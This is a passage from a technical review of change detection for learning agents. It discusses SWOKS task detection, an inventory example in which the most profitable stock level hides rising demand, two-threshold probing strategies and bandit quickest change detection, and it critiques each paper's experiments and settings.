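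A match found this way is weaker evidence than an alarm because, as Dick and colleagues acknowledge, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two tasks are the same. But they argue that if the agent can't tell two tasks apart, it is reasonable to treat them as one.

The search takes longer as the number of stored policies grows. Dick and colleagues call this "an intrinsic property of the problem", and their example of a goal in an unknown corner partly supports this, because an agent can only tell apart two tasks that differ in the reward at one place by visiting that place. But SWOKS also has to repeat the old policy because it stores each task as the data one policy produced. MBCD stores predictions for each state and action, so it can score every step against all its known tasks, whatever policy the agent is using. With such predictions, an agent in the square arena could walk along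 the walls and check all four corners in one trip. They would save much less time in the tree, where each episode ends at a single leaf.

Dick and colleagues also suggest shortening the search when tasks look different. The agent could first use its observations to pick out the most similar old tasks, then run only those tasks' policies.

### Three experiments

Dick and colleagues tested SWOKS on three sets of tasks.

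| | Tree graph | Grid | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | which of four leaves gave the reward | where the walls stood | a joint, the wind or the target speed |
| Steps per task | about 384,000 | about 512,000 | 40,000 |
| Runs shown | 5 | 2 | average of 5 |
| Results shown | rewards and task labels | rewards and test results | rewards only |

The tree was a small version of the CT-graph, with four leaves and two forks on the way to each. The pictures and the effects of actions were the same in all four tasks, so only the reward changed between them. The agent met the tasks in the order 1-2-3-4, then repeated them. SWOKS learned all four. A second method, TFCL (Task-Free Continual Learning), which trains one network and consolidates what it has learned whenever performance is stable, could not maintain its performance on all of them. Its failure shows that labels are useful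 here, since an agent with one network can't head for a different leaf in each task when the pictures are the same. Because TFCL doesn't detect changes, the comparison doesn't show how well SWOKS detects them relative to another detector.

On the tree graph, the labels also depended on the correction factor β. With β = 1.4, SWOKS labelled tasks 2, 3 and 4 as task 1, while with smaller values it told them apart. A larger β prevents false alarms but also makes different tasks look the same.

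In the grid, the agent had to get past walls to reach a goal, and the walls were in different places in each of the three tasks. SWOKS learned the first two tasks but not the third. It still gave the third task its own label, so the agent doesn't have to master a task for its data to look distinctive. In one of the two runs, SWOKS mislabelled task 2 as task 1, but this did not reduce the reward.

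Dick and colleagues describe the grid as a test of changes in the input distribution, but moving a wall changes both the pictures and where the agent can go, so the transitions shift too. None of the three experiments changes the input distribution alone. The reported mix-up of two tasks also occurred in the experiment where the tasks looked different, which would be surprising if changes in the pictures were easy to detect. This is weak evidence, though, because it is only one error in two runs.

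The Half-Cheetah experiment used the four conditions from the MBCD study: normal running, a faulty joint, wind and a different target speed. The agent observed 17 numbers describing the robot's position and movement. Dick and colleagues state that only the transitions changed, but their appendix lists a change in the target speed from 1.5 to 2.0, and Alegre and colleagues class this kind of change as a change in the reward. The experiment therefore contains changes in both the transitions and the reward.

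These experiments compared SWOKS with MBCD and 3RL (Replay-based Recurrent Reinforcement Learning). 3RL's performance levelled off with a single policy that worked fairly well on every task. MBCD sometimes gave similar tasks the same label, which lowered its reward. It also ran without the simulated experience it normally trains on, so that all three methods had the same kind of input. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well MBCD would have done with that experience.

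The published settings do not fit this experiment, because the wait of 50,000 steps is longer than a task, which lasts 40,000. If SWOKS waited that long after each alarm, it would detect the first three changes at least 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 steps late. The policy copies have the same problem, because 50 iterations in this experiment are 50,000 steps. The good results probably came from other settings, which the appendix does not list.

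The plots show that SWOKS can often assign useful labels, but the paper gives no detection delays or error rates in the main text or the appendix.

### Random and learned policies

The experiments also don't test the claim about random policies. Dick and colleagues never run the detector on data from a random policy, so they can't show how much a learned policy helps. A simple, direct test would use the same tree and detector to compare an agent that acts at random with one that follows its trained policy.

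In their tree, the random agent would probably do badly, since it reaches the rewarded leaf about once in 243 episodes by the formula that Soltoggio and colleagues give for the CT-graph. The design favours a trained agent, because every task change immediately removes the reward from the leaf it visits. If a better reward appeared elsewhere instead, the change could be dormant, in the sense of *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, and SWOKS would never start running its old policies.

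In their abstract, Dick and colleagues extend the claim to transition shifts, where it is even weaker. Some policy has to produce the data for both transition and input shifts, so it doesn't follow that transition shifts are harder to detect. MBCD detected a faulty joint within a few steps, and a random policy that moves every joint might reveal the same fault quickly if the agent records its actions.

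### Choosing old policies without a trial run

A later method from the same research group avoids running old policies one by one. In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) summarize each task's states, actions and rewards as a list of numbers, using a Wasserstein distance to a fixed reference set. Their agent compares the current task's list with those of all its old tasks, builds a new policy from the masks of the most similar tasks, and repeats the comparison as new data come in.

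On 28 CT-graph tasks, the agent earned its first reward after 2,340 steps on average, compared with 5,830 for an earlier method that also selects masks by similarity. Average performance over training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.94 with old policies' masks chosen by similarity and 0.35 with the same number chosen at random.

Nath and colleagues also measured directly how much each old policy helped with each new task. Similarity predicted this benefit fairly well in the CT-graph, with a correlation of 0.67, and less well in 16 grid tasks, with a correlation of 0.48. In the grid, 47 pairings of an old policy with a later task would have been helpful, but the method regularly chose only 19 of them. In ten robot-arm tasks, agents using the method learned more slowly on average than agents starting from scratch.

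These results support the suggestion that data from the new task can narrow the search for an old policy, but they don't remove the difficulty of the four corners. The CT-graph and grid tasks came in families with different observations, so observations alone could rule out many old policies before the agent found any reward. The agent was also told when the task changed, so the experiments test whether it can find related tasks but not whether it can detect a change.

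### When a teammate is still learning

With several agents, one agent's learning can look to another like a change in the task, as with the second agent that worked the gates in the tree. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the effect in terms of expected return, which can change for an agent even though its own policy and the environment remain the same. The same effect appears in the transition probabilities. With two agents, i and j, that both observe the state, the probability that agent i faces is

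Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ over aⱼ of πⱼ(aⱼ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

If agent j learns a new policy πⱼ, Tᵢ can change while T stays the same. A detector that records only agent i's actions would treat this as a transition shift. If it also records agent j's actions, it can test T itself, and πⱼ cancels from the likelihood ratio just as agent i's own policy does.

The speaker and listener studied by Saberi Khomami and Vassileva could produce a similar false alarm. Suppose the speaker has learned to send one signal for a red goal and another for a blue goal, and then swaps them. The listener follows the signals as before and goes to the wrong landmark, so the team's reward falls, as it would if someone had moved the goal. The two causes look the same in a record of the total reward, but a record of the goal, the signal and the listener's movements would show that the speaker had changed its signals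 while the reward for reaching each landmark stayed the same.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva mention this problem as background to their September 2026 study but don't test it separately. Both of their agents learn throughout. To measure the effect, they could freeze both agents, then let only the speaker resume learning and count the alarms while the task stays the same.

Their results also depend heavily on the detector's settings, including the number of episodes over which it smooths the rewards and the weight it gives to past variation. For the change in landmark colours, they tried five combinations of settings, with three runs of each.

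| Setting | Average delay, in episodes | False alarms in the first 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen setting, smoothing over 8 episodes | 262 | 8 |
| Smoothing over 5 episodes | 674 | 21 |
| Smoothing over 10 episodes | 1,100 | 8 |
| More weight on past variation | 142 | 44 |
| No weight on past variation | no detection | 0 |

Smoothing over slightly fewer or slightly more episodes made the detector much slower. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared these settings on the same three runs they used to report the detector's performance on the colour change, so the delay on a new run may be longer than 262 episodes. They chose their setting as a compromise between speed and false alarms. Putting more weight on past variation cut the delay by almost half but raised the false alarm rate from about one every 2,400 episodes to one every 450.

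## A shop with empty shelves: when the most profitable policy is slow to notice a change

In the maze, an agent trained to collect the reward was the first to detect that it was gone. But in a shop, the policy that earns the most can be poor at detecting changes. It stocks just enough to meet the usual demand, and a shopkeeper who sells out learns only that demand was at least as large as the stock. If demand rises, the extra customers leave without buying, and nobody records them.

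To treat the shop as a reinforcement learning task, let the state be the number of units left at closing time and the action be the number the shopkeeper orders, which arrives before opening. If the shop opens with y units and demand is a random number D, it sells min(y, D) units and keeps the rest. A change in the distribution of D is a transition shift, because it alters the probabilities of ending the day with different numbers of units. It usually alters the average reward too.

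### What different stock levels show

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses a shop with room for five units. The shop buys each unit for 3, sells it for 8 and pays 2 for each unit left overnight. Suppose daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for the number of independent arrivals, and its mean doubles from 2 to 4. The table compares policies that each refill the shelf to a fixed level every morning. The profits leave out rent and a small order fee, which average the same at every level. The evidence is the KL divergence per day, and the delay is for a detector that allows one false alarm per million days.

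| Units each morning | Daily profit before the change | Average sales before and after | Evidence per day | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.05 | 0.86, 0.98 | 0.09 | 157 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 1.46, 1.89 | 0.25 | 54 |
| 3 | 6.47 | 1.78, 2.65 | 0.43 | 32 |
| 4 | 5.47 | 1.92, 3.22 | 0.57 | 24 |
| 5 | 3.84 | 1.98, 3.59 | 0.67 | 21 |

Stocking three units earns the most before the change, but stocking five makes the change detectable soonest. With one unit, sales rise by only 0.12 a day although demand has doubled. Selling out is then weak evidence of a change, because it happens on 86 per cent of days before the change and 98 per cent after, so each sold-out day adds only 0.13 to a CUSUM total. With five units, a sold-out day adds 1.95, because demand reaches five on 5 per cent of days before the change and 37 per cent after.

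Full shelves are best for detecting a change in demand because a fuller shelf never gives less evidence, whatever the old and new demand may be. Anyone who knows how much a five-unit shelf sold can work out what a three-unit shelf would have sold by counting every figure above three as three. Chen and colleagues call full shelves a universal policy for detecting changes, and support this with intuition and simulations.

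A random policy that orders zero to five units with equal probability, and turns away what doesn't fit, gives about 0.39 per day after the change, slightly less than the most profitable policy. Random orders often leave the shelf nearly empty, so they work less well than deliberately filling it.

Low stock hides a rise in demand more than a fall. If mean demand drops from 4 to 2, a one-unit shelf gives evidence of 0.16 per day, nearly twice the figure for the rise, because an unsold unit was rare before the drop. With five units, the fall gives 0.60 and the rise 0.67. The asymmetry between losses and gains in the maze therefore appears here too, but only when stock is low.

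### The information number

The evidence column in the table is the information number I(π) of each policy. Banerjee and colleagues write it as a limit, with data from the changed task:

I(π) = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) Σₖ log [ T₁(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) / T₀(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) ], summed over k = 1, …, n

The delays in the table are ln(η)/I(π), with η equal to one million days, and no other detector can guarantee much shorter delays under the same policy. A shopkeeper who keeps three units on the shelf therefore can't get the delay far below 32 days by using a better detector, but can by ordering more units.

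Knowing how often changes happen shortens the delay only slightly. If demand has a 1 per cent chance of changing each day, the delay is about |ln ζ| / (I(π) + |ln 0.99|), where ζ is the probability that the alarm is false. The |ln 0.99| term adds only 0.01 to the 0.43 from the sales. Without any evidence from the sales, the shopkeeper would have to wait about 460 days for the probability of a change to reach 99 per cent.

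Keeping the shelf full all the time is usually too expensive, because it costs 2.63 a day before the change. After the change, five units is the most profitable stock level, and a shelf of three loses 2.56 a day until the alarm, or about 82 over 32 days. A permanently full shelf therefore pays only if demand changes within about a month.

### Filling the shelf only on suspicion

Banerjee and colleagues propose a compromise with two thresholds, B and a higher one, A. While the detector's total is at or below B, the agent follows the policy with the highest reward in the old task. Between B and A it follows the most informative policy, and if the total falls back to B or below, it switches back to the first policy. Once the total passes A, the agent adopts the best policy for the new task.

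In the shop, let B be 2 and A be 13.8, the threshold for one false alarm per million days. With three units on the shelf, each sold-out day adds 0.86, so three in a row bring the total to 2.57, above B, and the shopkeeper starts filling the shelf. If demand hasn't changed, an ordinary day with two sales then subtracts 0.61, and the shopkeeper goes back to stocking three units the next morning. If demand has doubled, a day with four sales adds 0.77, and a day when the full shelf sells out adds 1.95. With three units on the shelf, either day would have added 0.86.

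Setting B equal to A gives a detector with a single threshold that never probes. Setting B to zero makes the agent probe at the slightest evidence of a change.

A stronger guarantee exists for a simpler problem, in which the observer chooses what to measure, such as which sensor to read, but the choice doesn't affect what happens next. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, use the better of two measurements while their running total is zero or above and the cheaper one while it is negative. They prove that the delay stays within a constant of the delay from always using the better measurement, even with a cap on how often the observer uses it before the change. The proof doesn't directly apply to a shop, where today's order affects tomorrow's stock.

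Banerjee and colleagues choose the informative action separately in each state:

π_KL(s) = the action a that maximizes KL(T₁(·|s, a) ‖ T₀(·|s, a))

This rule counts only the evidence from the next step, regardless of where the action leads. It works in the shop because a single order fills the shelf from any starting level. It could fail in the maze if a change affected only one fork near the leaves, because every turn before that fork would give zero evidence and the rule would not favor the turns that lead there. Treating the KL divergence as a long-run reward, as Russo and Proutiere do, avoids this problem.

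The rule also requires the new transition probabilities. If they are unknown, Banerjee and colleagues suggest choosing the action that gives the most evidence in the worst case, but they report no tests of this. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) proves that a similar worst-case approach works for choosing measurements. The shop doesn't need this approach to choose how much to stock, because a full shelf is the most informative whatever the new demand is, but the detector still needs some way to score the sales.

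### The gain when both demand distributions are known

Banerjee and colleagues tested the strategy on shops with room for 10 or 20 units. Demand followed a Poisson distribution with mean 2 and had a 1 per cent chance at each step of changing to a uniform distribution, in which large demands are as likely as small ones. The agent knew both distributions and saw its stock and orders. In the table, the oracle is a policy that switches at exactly the right time, and costs are discounted totals averaged over 1,000 runs.

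| Room | Cost of a lost sale | I(π), most profitable policy | I(π), maximum | Oracle | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2.56 | 8.45 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 |
| 20 | 200 | 2.56 | 8.45 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 |
| 20 | 300 | 3.24 | 8.45 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.17 | 1.72 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.42 | 1.72 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 |
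| 10 | 300 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 |

In the first row, the second threshold removes 43 per cent of the extra cost of not knowing when demand changed. Based on the information numbers, detecting a change should take about five steps under the most profitable policy and two under the most informative one, at a rate of one false alarm per million steps. Each lost sale costs 100, so even a few steps of delay are expensive.

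The direction of these results was nearly certain in advance, because the one-threshold strategy is the two-threshold strategy with B = A, and Banerjee and colleagues tuned the thresholds of both to minimize cost. The size of the gain is more useful to know. Relative to the oracle's advantage, it was smallest in the last row, where a lost sale is so costly that the profitable policy already stocks nearly enough to give the maximum information.

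They also compared the two-threshold strategy with an approximate solution to the full planning problem, in which the agent treats the current demand distribution as a hidden part of the state. In principle, such planning can weigh the value of information against its cost at every step. The approximation cost 4,688 in the first setting and did slightly worse than the two-threshold strategy in all six settings. Acting at random throughout cost 16,489, but this is weak evidence about how well random orders reveal a change, because the random agent never used what it could have detected.

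### When the agent has to learn the policy

Chen and colleagues removed the assumption that the agent knows the demand distributions. Their agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state from experience. The detector watches only the reward. To detect a rise, it updates

W ← max(0, W + R − μ₀ − ησ₀)

where R is the latest reward, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in steps 500 to 600. Here η is an allowance for small fluctuations, not the time to a false alarm. A mirror-image version detects falls. Demand changed at step 1,000.

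They compared the learned policy with one that always fills the shelf. The table gives average delays in steps, with two settings of the allowance for each change in demand.

| Mean demand | Larger allowance: full shelves | Larger allowance: learned policy | Smaller allowance: full shelves | Smaller allowance: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 19 | 175 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.5 to 3.5 | 13 | 95 | 12 | 35 |
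| 2 to 3 | 63 | 344 | 50 | 225 |
| 4 to 1.8 | 96 | 228 | 26 | 53 |
| 3 to 1 | 49 | 165 | 17.5 | 22 |
| 3.5 to 2.5 | 89 | 170 | 109 | 160 |

Keeping the shelves full led to faster detection in every comparison. In the first, where the gap is largest, 0.66 per cent of runs with full shelves raised a false alarm, compared with 1.01 per cent with the learned policy. False alarm rates in the other comparisons were also around 1 per cent or lower. The learned policy took 2.9 to 9.2 times as long to detect a rise in demand, but only 1.3 to 3.4 times as long to detect a fall. This fits the calculation that low stock mainly hides rises. The learned policy also had an incentive to stock more before a fall, when demand was still high.

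Hidden demand explains only part of the gap between 19 and 175 steps. At a mean demand of 2, the most profitable stock level is three units, which gives about two thirds as much evidence as a full shelf of five. If the detector ran for the 400 steps between the end of the baseline and the change, the reported false alarm rates amount to one false alarm every 40,000 to 60,000 steps. The shortest possible delays would then be about 16 steps with five units and 25 with three. The full-shelf detector came close to its limit at 19 steps, while the detector with the learned policy took 175, seven times its limit.

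The allowance is one likely reason. Doubling demand raises the average reward by about 0.8 standard deviations when the shelf is full, 0.55 when it holds three units and 0.4 when it holds two, so an allowance of 0.3 removes most of the signal when the shelf is low. Another possible reason is that 500 steps of learning left the agent with a policy that stocked too little even for the old demand.

Chen and colleagues tested the two-threshold strategy with an allowance of 0.92 and demand falling from 4 to 1.8. The average delay was 145 steps, compared with 227 for one threshold, and the reward after the change was 264, compared with 185. An oracle earned 424, and an agent that ignored the change lost 3,210. But in the table, the learned policy with an allowance of 0.7 has a delay of only 53 steps and a false alarm rate of 0.8 per cent, so lowering the allowance reduced the delay more than adding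 the informative policy did.

At the stated prices, the fall in demand lowers the average reward on a full shelf by about 0.86 standard deviations, and an allowance of 0.92 more than cancels this. The total therefore tends to drift back to zero even after the change, and the alarm goes off only after a run of unusually bad days.

At these prices, the experiment may involve no trade-off between profit and information before the change. An extra unit earns 5 if it sells and costs 2 if it doesn't, so it is worth stocking if its chance of selling is above two in seven, or 29 per cent. With a mean demand of 4, the fifth unit sells on 37 per cent of days, so full shelves are both the most informative and the most profitable policy. They would earn about 9.8 per step before the change, while the learning agents earned about 8.5, going by the reported totals. Full shelves are also best for both profit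 and information before the change in a second test, which had room for seven units and a mean demand that fell from 6 to 2.5. In that test, the second threshold cut the delay from 139 steps to 63. Both tests show that full shelves beat an imperfectly learned policy, but neither shows how much profit an agent should give up for information.

Watching rewards creates a further difficulty, because the detector keeps the learned policy's baseline after the agent switches to full shelves. In a shop where full shelves do reduce profit, the switch alone would lower the reward. This could cause a detector that tests for a fall to signal a change in demand when there was none, and it would hide part of any rise from a detector that tests for one. A separate baseline for each policy would solve this. The 2017 version doesn't have the problem, because its score depends on how likely each result was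 given the stock and the order.

### An alarm threshold that depends on the stock

In *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022) study an agent that follows the best policy for the old task and then switches once to the best policy for the new one. They leave out the informative policy and ask when the agent should switch if switching early and switching late both cost money.

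The agent keeps a running probability p that the change has happened. If the chance of a change is ρ per step, the update after each step is

p̄ = p + ρ(1 − p)

p_new = p̄L/(p̄L + 1 − p̄)

where L is the likelihood ratio of the latest result, as in CUSUM but without the logarithm. Suppose p is 0.5 in the shop where mean demand may have doubled, and ρ is 0.01. After a sold-out day, p rises to 0.54 if the shelf held one unit and to 0.88 if it held five.

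Dahlin and colleagues prove that the best rule is to switch when p reaches a threshold that depends on the current state. For example, a shopkeeper may do better to wait if the next day will be very informative. The proof applies to an approximate version of the problem, which assumes that the system soon forgets the state it started in after each switch.

Dahlin and colleagues tested the rule on a version of the 2017 inventory problem, with room for 10 or 15 units. Its costs were within 3.4 per cent of those of an oracle, a controller that sees the change, and within 1 per cent in four of six settings. In the 2017 experiments, one threshold had costs 12 to 38 per cent above the oracle's. However, Dahlin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, so their totals include many more ordinary days and the same loss is a smaller percentage. We therefore can't tell from the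 two sets of results how much of the difference comes from the better rule. The results do suggest that an agent can sometimes do well without probing, if its profitable policy already gives enough evidence.

### When sales never raise suspicion

The two-threshold strategy starts to probe only when the detector's total reaches B. Suppose at least three customers came every day before the change and at least six come every day after it. A shop that stocks three units sells out every day in both cases, so the total stays at zero and the shopkeeper never fills the shelf. This is another case of dormant drift, because the information number of the profitable policy is zero. A policy that probes only after its data suggest a change can't detect this one.

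The agent in *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio, 2026) therefore fills the shelf at random times, whether or not anything looks unusual. It doesn't know the demand distribution or how often it changes. It rules out stock levels that have proved too costly and uses the highest remaining level, since sales at that level show what every lower level would have earned. Those sales can't show changes that affect only higher levels, so the agent sometimes fills the shelf for several days in a row. It needs about four times as many days to look for a change half as large, and it schedules these longer searches less often.

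With this probing, the agent's regret over T days with S periods of constant demand grows roughly as √(ST), the best possible rate. *Learning When to Restart* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same rate for goods that the shop can't carry over to the next day, whether it sees all demand or only sales. Hidden demand may still cost the shop money, but it doesn't make regret grow at a faster rate.

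If the shop takes orders from customers it can't serve at once, it sees all demand and has no need to probe. In the example with doubled demand, every stock level would then give evidence of 0.77 per day. How much evidence a policy gives therefore depends on what the shop records, and listing the customers who left empty-handed would help detect a change as much as keeping the shelves full.

Slow deliveries make probing harder. Today's order affects sales only days later, so a larger order has no benefit under a rule that counts only the next step's evidence. Lowering the stock from a full shelf also takes time, and in Amiri and colleagues' method each reduction interrupts the run of data needed to estimate costs. They instead use the shape of the cost curve, which falls and then rises as the stock level increases. If the best level moves from below the current stock to above it, the costs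 at the old best level and the current level can't both stay the same, and the agent can observe both without ordering more.

The difference may be too small to detect if the current stock is very close to the old best level. The agent therefore always keeps its stock slightly above that level, paying a little for the information. *Inventory Management with Partially Observed Nonstationary Demand* (2012) reports a similar result for a manager who plans ahead with known demand models but sees only sales. The best policy is generally to hold extra stock to learn more about demand. In some of the paper's examples, seeing only sales raised inventory costs by up to 15 per cent.

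In the simulations by Amiri and colleagues, hidden demand made almost no difference to regret. With immediate delivery and about log T periods of constant demand, regret was 110 per cent of the best possible cost when the shop saw all demand and 113 per cent when it saw only sales. But a lost sale cost 49 times as much as holding a unit for a day. At that ratio, the best stock level covers demand on about 98 per cent of days, so the most profitable shop rarely has an empty shelf.

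## Choosing which sensor or machine part to test

In the shop, a full shelf gives the most evidence whatever the new demand is, so the shopkeeper always knows how to test for a change. The choice is harder for an engineer who looks after four machines but can listen to only one at a time, because the best one to listen to is the one that is going wrong, and the engineer doesn't yet know which one that is.

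In controlled sensing, or bandit change detection, the agent picks one of several data streams at each step and sees a single reading from it. At an unknown time, the distribution of readings changes in some streams but not others. The task has no states, so, as in the problem that Lubenia and Banerjee studied, the agent's choice doesn't affect what happens next.

### A limit on speed and an adaptive rule

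Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, prove a lower bound on the delay. Suppose that when nothing changes, the detector may raise an alarm in the first m steps with a probability of at most α. Let D_max be the KL divergence of the stream that changes most. If the change comes at the start, the average delay is at least

min( ln(1/α) / (20 · D_max), m/2 )

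In the proof, each look at a stream adds that stream's KL divergence to the average evidence, so n looks add at most n · D_max, however the agent divides them among the streams. A detector that rarely raises false alarms but usually detects a change soon after it happens needs evidence proportional to ln(1/α). Even an agent that knew in advance which stream would change most could do no better than watch that stream all the time.

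Gopalan and colleagues then give a rule for an agent that lacks this knowledge. The agent does know how each stream normally behaves and has a finite list of possible changes. On a small share ε of steps, it observes a stream chosen at random. It uses these random observations to keep a CUSUM total for each possible change, and takes the change with the highest total as its current guess. On all other steps, it observes the stream that would give the most evidence of that change. It decides when to raise the alarm using separate totals based only on these targeted observations.

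The experiments tested the rule on a row of 10 to 25 locations. At step 40, the mean reading at one location rose from 0 to 1, with a noise variance of 0.5, and the agent explored on 20 per cent of steps. The table gives the average delay in steps over 5,000 runs. The oracle is told in advance which location will change, and the last adaptive column shows a variant that bases its guess on all its readings.

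| Locations | Oracle | Adaptive rule | Adaptive rule, all readings | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 112 | 98 | 306 |
| 15 | 31 | 158 | 129 | 460 |
| 20 | 31 | 196 | 163 | 616 |
| 25 | 31 | 253 | 191 | 764 |

The random policy took about 10 times as long as the oracle to detect the change with 10 locations and about 25 times as long with 25, because on average it checked the changed location only once in every 10 or 25 looks. Only the readings change in this experiment, as in an input shift, so input shifts can also be slow to detect when the agent has to choose where to look.

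The adaptive rule took about a third as long as the random policy. With 25 locations, it took eight times as long as the oracle, although Gopalan and colleagues describe it as close to optimal. It probably spent most of that time finding the changed location. If 80 per cent of its observations were of that location, the rule would need about 39 steps to raise the alarm, leaving 214 for the search. Random exploration reaches the changed location once in 125 steps, so the search took less time than random exploration would need, on average, to visit it twice.

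A sensor that covers several locations at once shortens the search but weakens each reading. In another test with 25 locations and a single change, the sensor combined five neighbouring locations in every look. The random policy took only 4.2 times as long as the oracle, because 5 of the 21 possible sensor positions included the changed location. But the four unchanged locations diluted the signal, so even the best position gave only a fifth as much evidence per look as a sensor aimed only at the changed location.

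Gopalan and colleagues also used recordings of four real machines. For each machine, they trained an autoencoder on normal sound and used its reconstruction error as the reading. They joined 10-second recordings end to end and switched one machine to faulty recordings after 6 or 21 normal ones. When the switch came after 21, the oracle raised its alarm about 40 seconds later. The adaptive rule was somewhat less consistent, and random listening was much slower. However, they put the fault only in the machine whose average error rose the most, from 7.8 to 18.0. They didn't test how long it would take to detect a fault in another of the machines, where the error rose only from 9.3 to 10.8.

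### Exploring less as false alarms become rarer

Gopalan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on their rule's delay, but it is far above the lower bound. Suppose four streams have readings with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of stream 3 rises from 0 to 1. Each reading of stream 3 then gives evidence of 0.5. If α is one in a million and ε is 0.2, the lower bound is 1.4 steps, while the main term of the upper bound is at least 276 steps.

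In *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023) criticize this gap, which is always a factor of more than 160. They also object that the limit on false alarms covers only the first m steps. A detector that always raised an alarm at step m + 1 would meet this limit and have no delay for a change at that step. They instead require an average time to a false alarm of at least η, and measure the delay for the worst possible change point and the worst possible record before it.

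Like Gopalan and colleagues, they make two assumptions. The first is that every possible change alters the behavior of at least one stream. Otherwise, some changes would be undetectable whatever the agent watched. The second is that, for any two possible changes, at least one stream behaves differently under one than under the other. Without this, the agent might be unable to learn which stream to watch. They don't require every stream to distinguish every pair of changes, because this is often impossible. For instance, an agent that watches only stream 1 can't tell a change in stream 2 from a change in stream 3.

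Under these assumptions and a technical condition on the noise, they prove that the shortest worst-case delay is about ln(η)/D_max when false alarms are rare. In the four-stream example, with one false alarm per million steps, this is 28 steps. They also give a rule for which the ratio of the delay to ln(η)/D_max tends to 1 as η grows.

The rule uses a window of recent readings to estimate which streams have changed, observes the most informative of them, and explores at random a few times per window. As η grows, the window lengthens more slowly than ln(η), and exploration takes up a shrinking share of it. A rule that always explores on 20 per cent of steps needs about 25 per cent more time than the oracle, even after finding the right stream.

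The window also keeps a long record of pre-change data from skewing the guess. This protection may matter less in practice than in the worst case, since Gopalan and colleagues found that their rule's average detection delay hardly depended on when the change came.

Veeravalli and colleagues simulated ten streams, three of which had their means rise by 0.5, 0.5 and 1. They compared their windowed rule with a simpler one that observes a stream until its CUSUM total reaches the alarm threshold or zero, and moves to the next stream if it reaches zero. The simpler rule can stay on a stream that has changed only a little. A rise of 0.5 gives a quarter as much evidence per observation as a rise of 1, so confirming it takes about four times as long. The windowed rule was faster on average. With a window of 20 steps, its delay was close to that of the simpler rule when the simpler rule was already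 observing the best stream as the change occurred.

### Evidence as a reward

The windowed rule has to compare every possible set of changed streams, which means 1,023 sets for ten streams. When it explores, it also picks a stream at random, so it is as likely to check one that seems normal as one that seems suspicious.

In March 2026, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, proposed a rule that avoids both problems. It treats the log-likelihood ratio of each reading as a reward, so that finding the most informative stream becomes an ordinary bandit task. It then uses UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit method that always picks the option with the highest plausible average reward. Each stream a has an index:

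index(a) = average score of a + √(4v · ln W / Nₐ)

Here Nₐ is the number of looks at the stream so far, v describes how noisy the scores are, and W is the number of steps after which the rule discards these averages and starts again. The second term is large for a stream with few looks, so the agent returns to it occasionally, but less often if its scores are low. Without the restarts, the agent would concentrate on whichever stream had the highest average score before the change and rarely look at the others.

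In the four-stream example, a look at stream 3 after the change scores 0.5 on average, and a look at any other stream scores −0.5. Suppose W is 100 and the change comes just as a window starts. If every look scored exactly its average, the agent would divide its looks as follows.

| Steps since the change | Looks at stream 3 | Looks at each other stream |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 9 | 3 |
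| 46 | 28 | 6 |
| 100 | 73 | 9 |

With a separate CUSUM total for each stream, the total for stream 3 reaches 13.8, the threshold for one false alarm per million steps, after about 28 looks. The agent reaches that point and raises the alarm about 46 steps after the change. An agent that watched only stream 3 would need 28 steps, and one that took the streams in turn would need 110. With 20 per cent exploration, the rule of Gopalan and colleagues would need about 35 steps once it had identified stream 3. It explores that stream only once in 20 steps, so if identifying the stream took two or three exploratory looks, the whole delay would be roughly 75 to 95 steps.

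If the change occurs mid-window, stream 3's earlier low scores keep its index low until the next restart. Huang and colleagues show that this adds at most W steps to the delay.

They prove that their rule also approaches the ln(η)/D_max limit. The number of looks UCB wastes grows only with the logarithm of the window length W, so the wasted share shrinks as W increases. But the guarantee applies only to very long windows. In the four-stream example, their bound on the delay becomes finite only when W reaches about 640, although the calculation above suggests that the rule already works well at W = 100.

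The simulations used much shorter windows, about 22 steps at one false alarm per million. Three of the ten streams changed, two of them only slightly. The rule had a shorter delay than the windowed rule, the stay-or-switch rule and taking turns, and it needed less computation per step than the windowed rule. These results support the rule in practice, but they don't test it under the conditions where the proof applies.

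The rule requires knowing the distribution of each stream before and after a change. Huang and colleagues also tried estimating these distributions from the readings. This version was faster than testing the streams in turn, but they have no proof for it. They want to use such rules in learning agents that restart after a change, because current agents usually detect changes by cycling through a set of exploratory actions, most of which may be uninformative.

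Liu, Guo and colleagues extended the approach in *FAST* (November 2026) to a continuous signal, such as a measurement across a landscape. The agent can sample the signal at only a few points at a time. Their lower bound has the same form, with D_max replaced by the evidence from the best set of points.

### Testing a part before a task needs it

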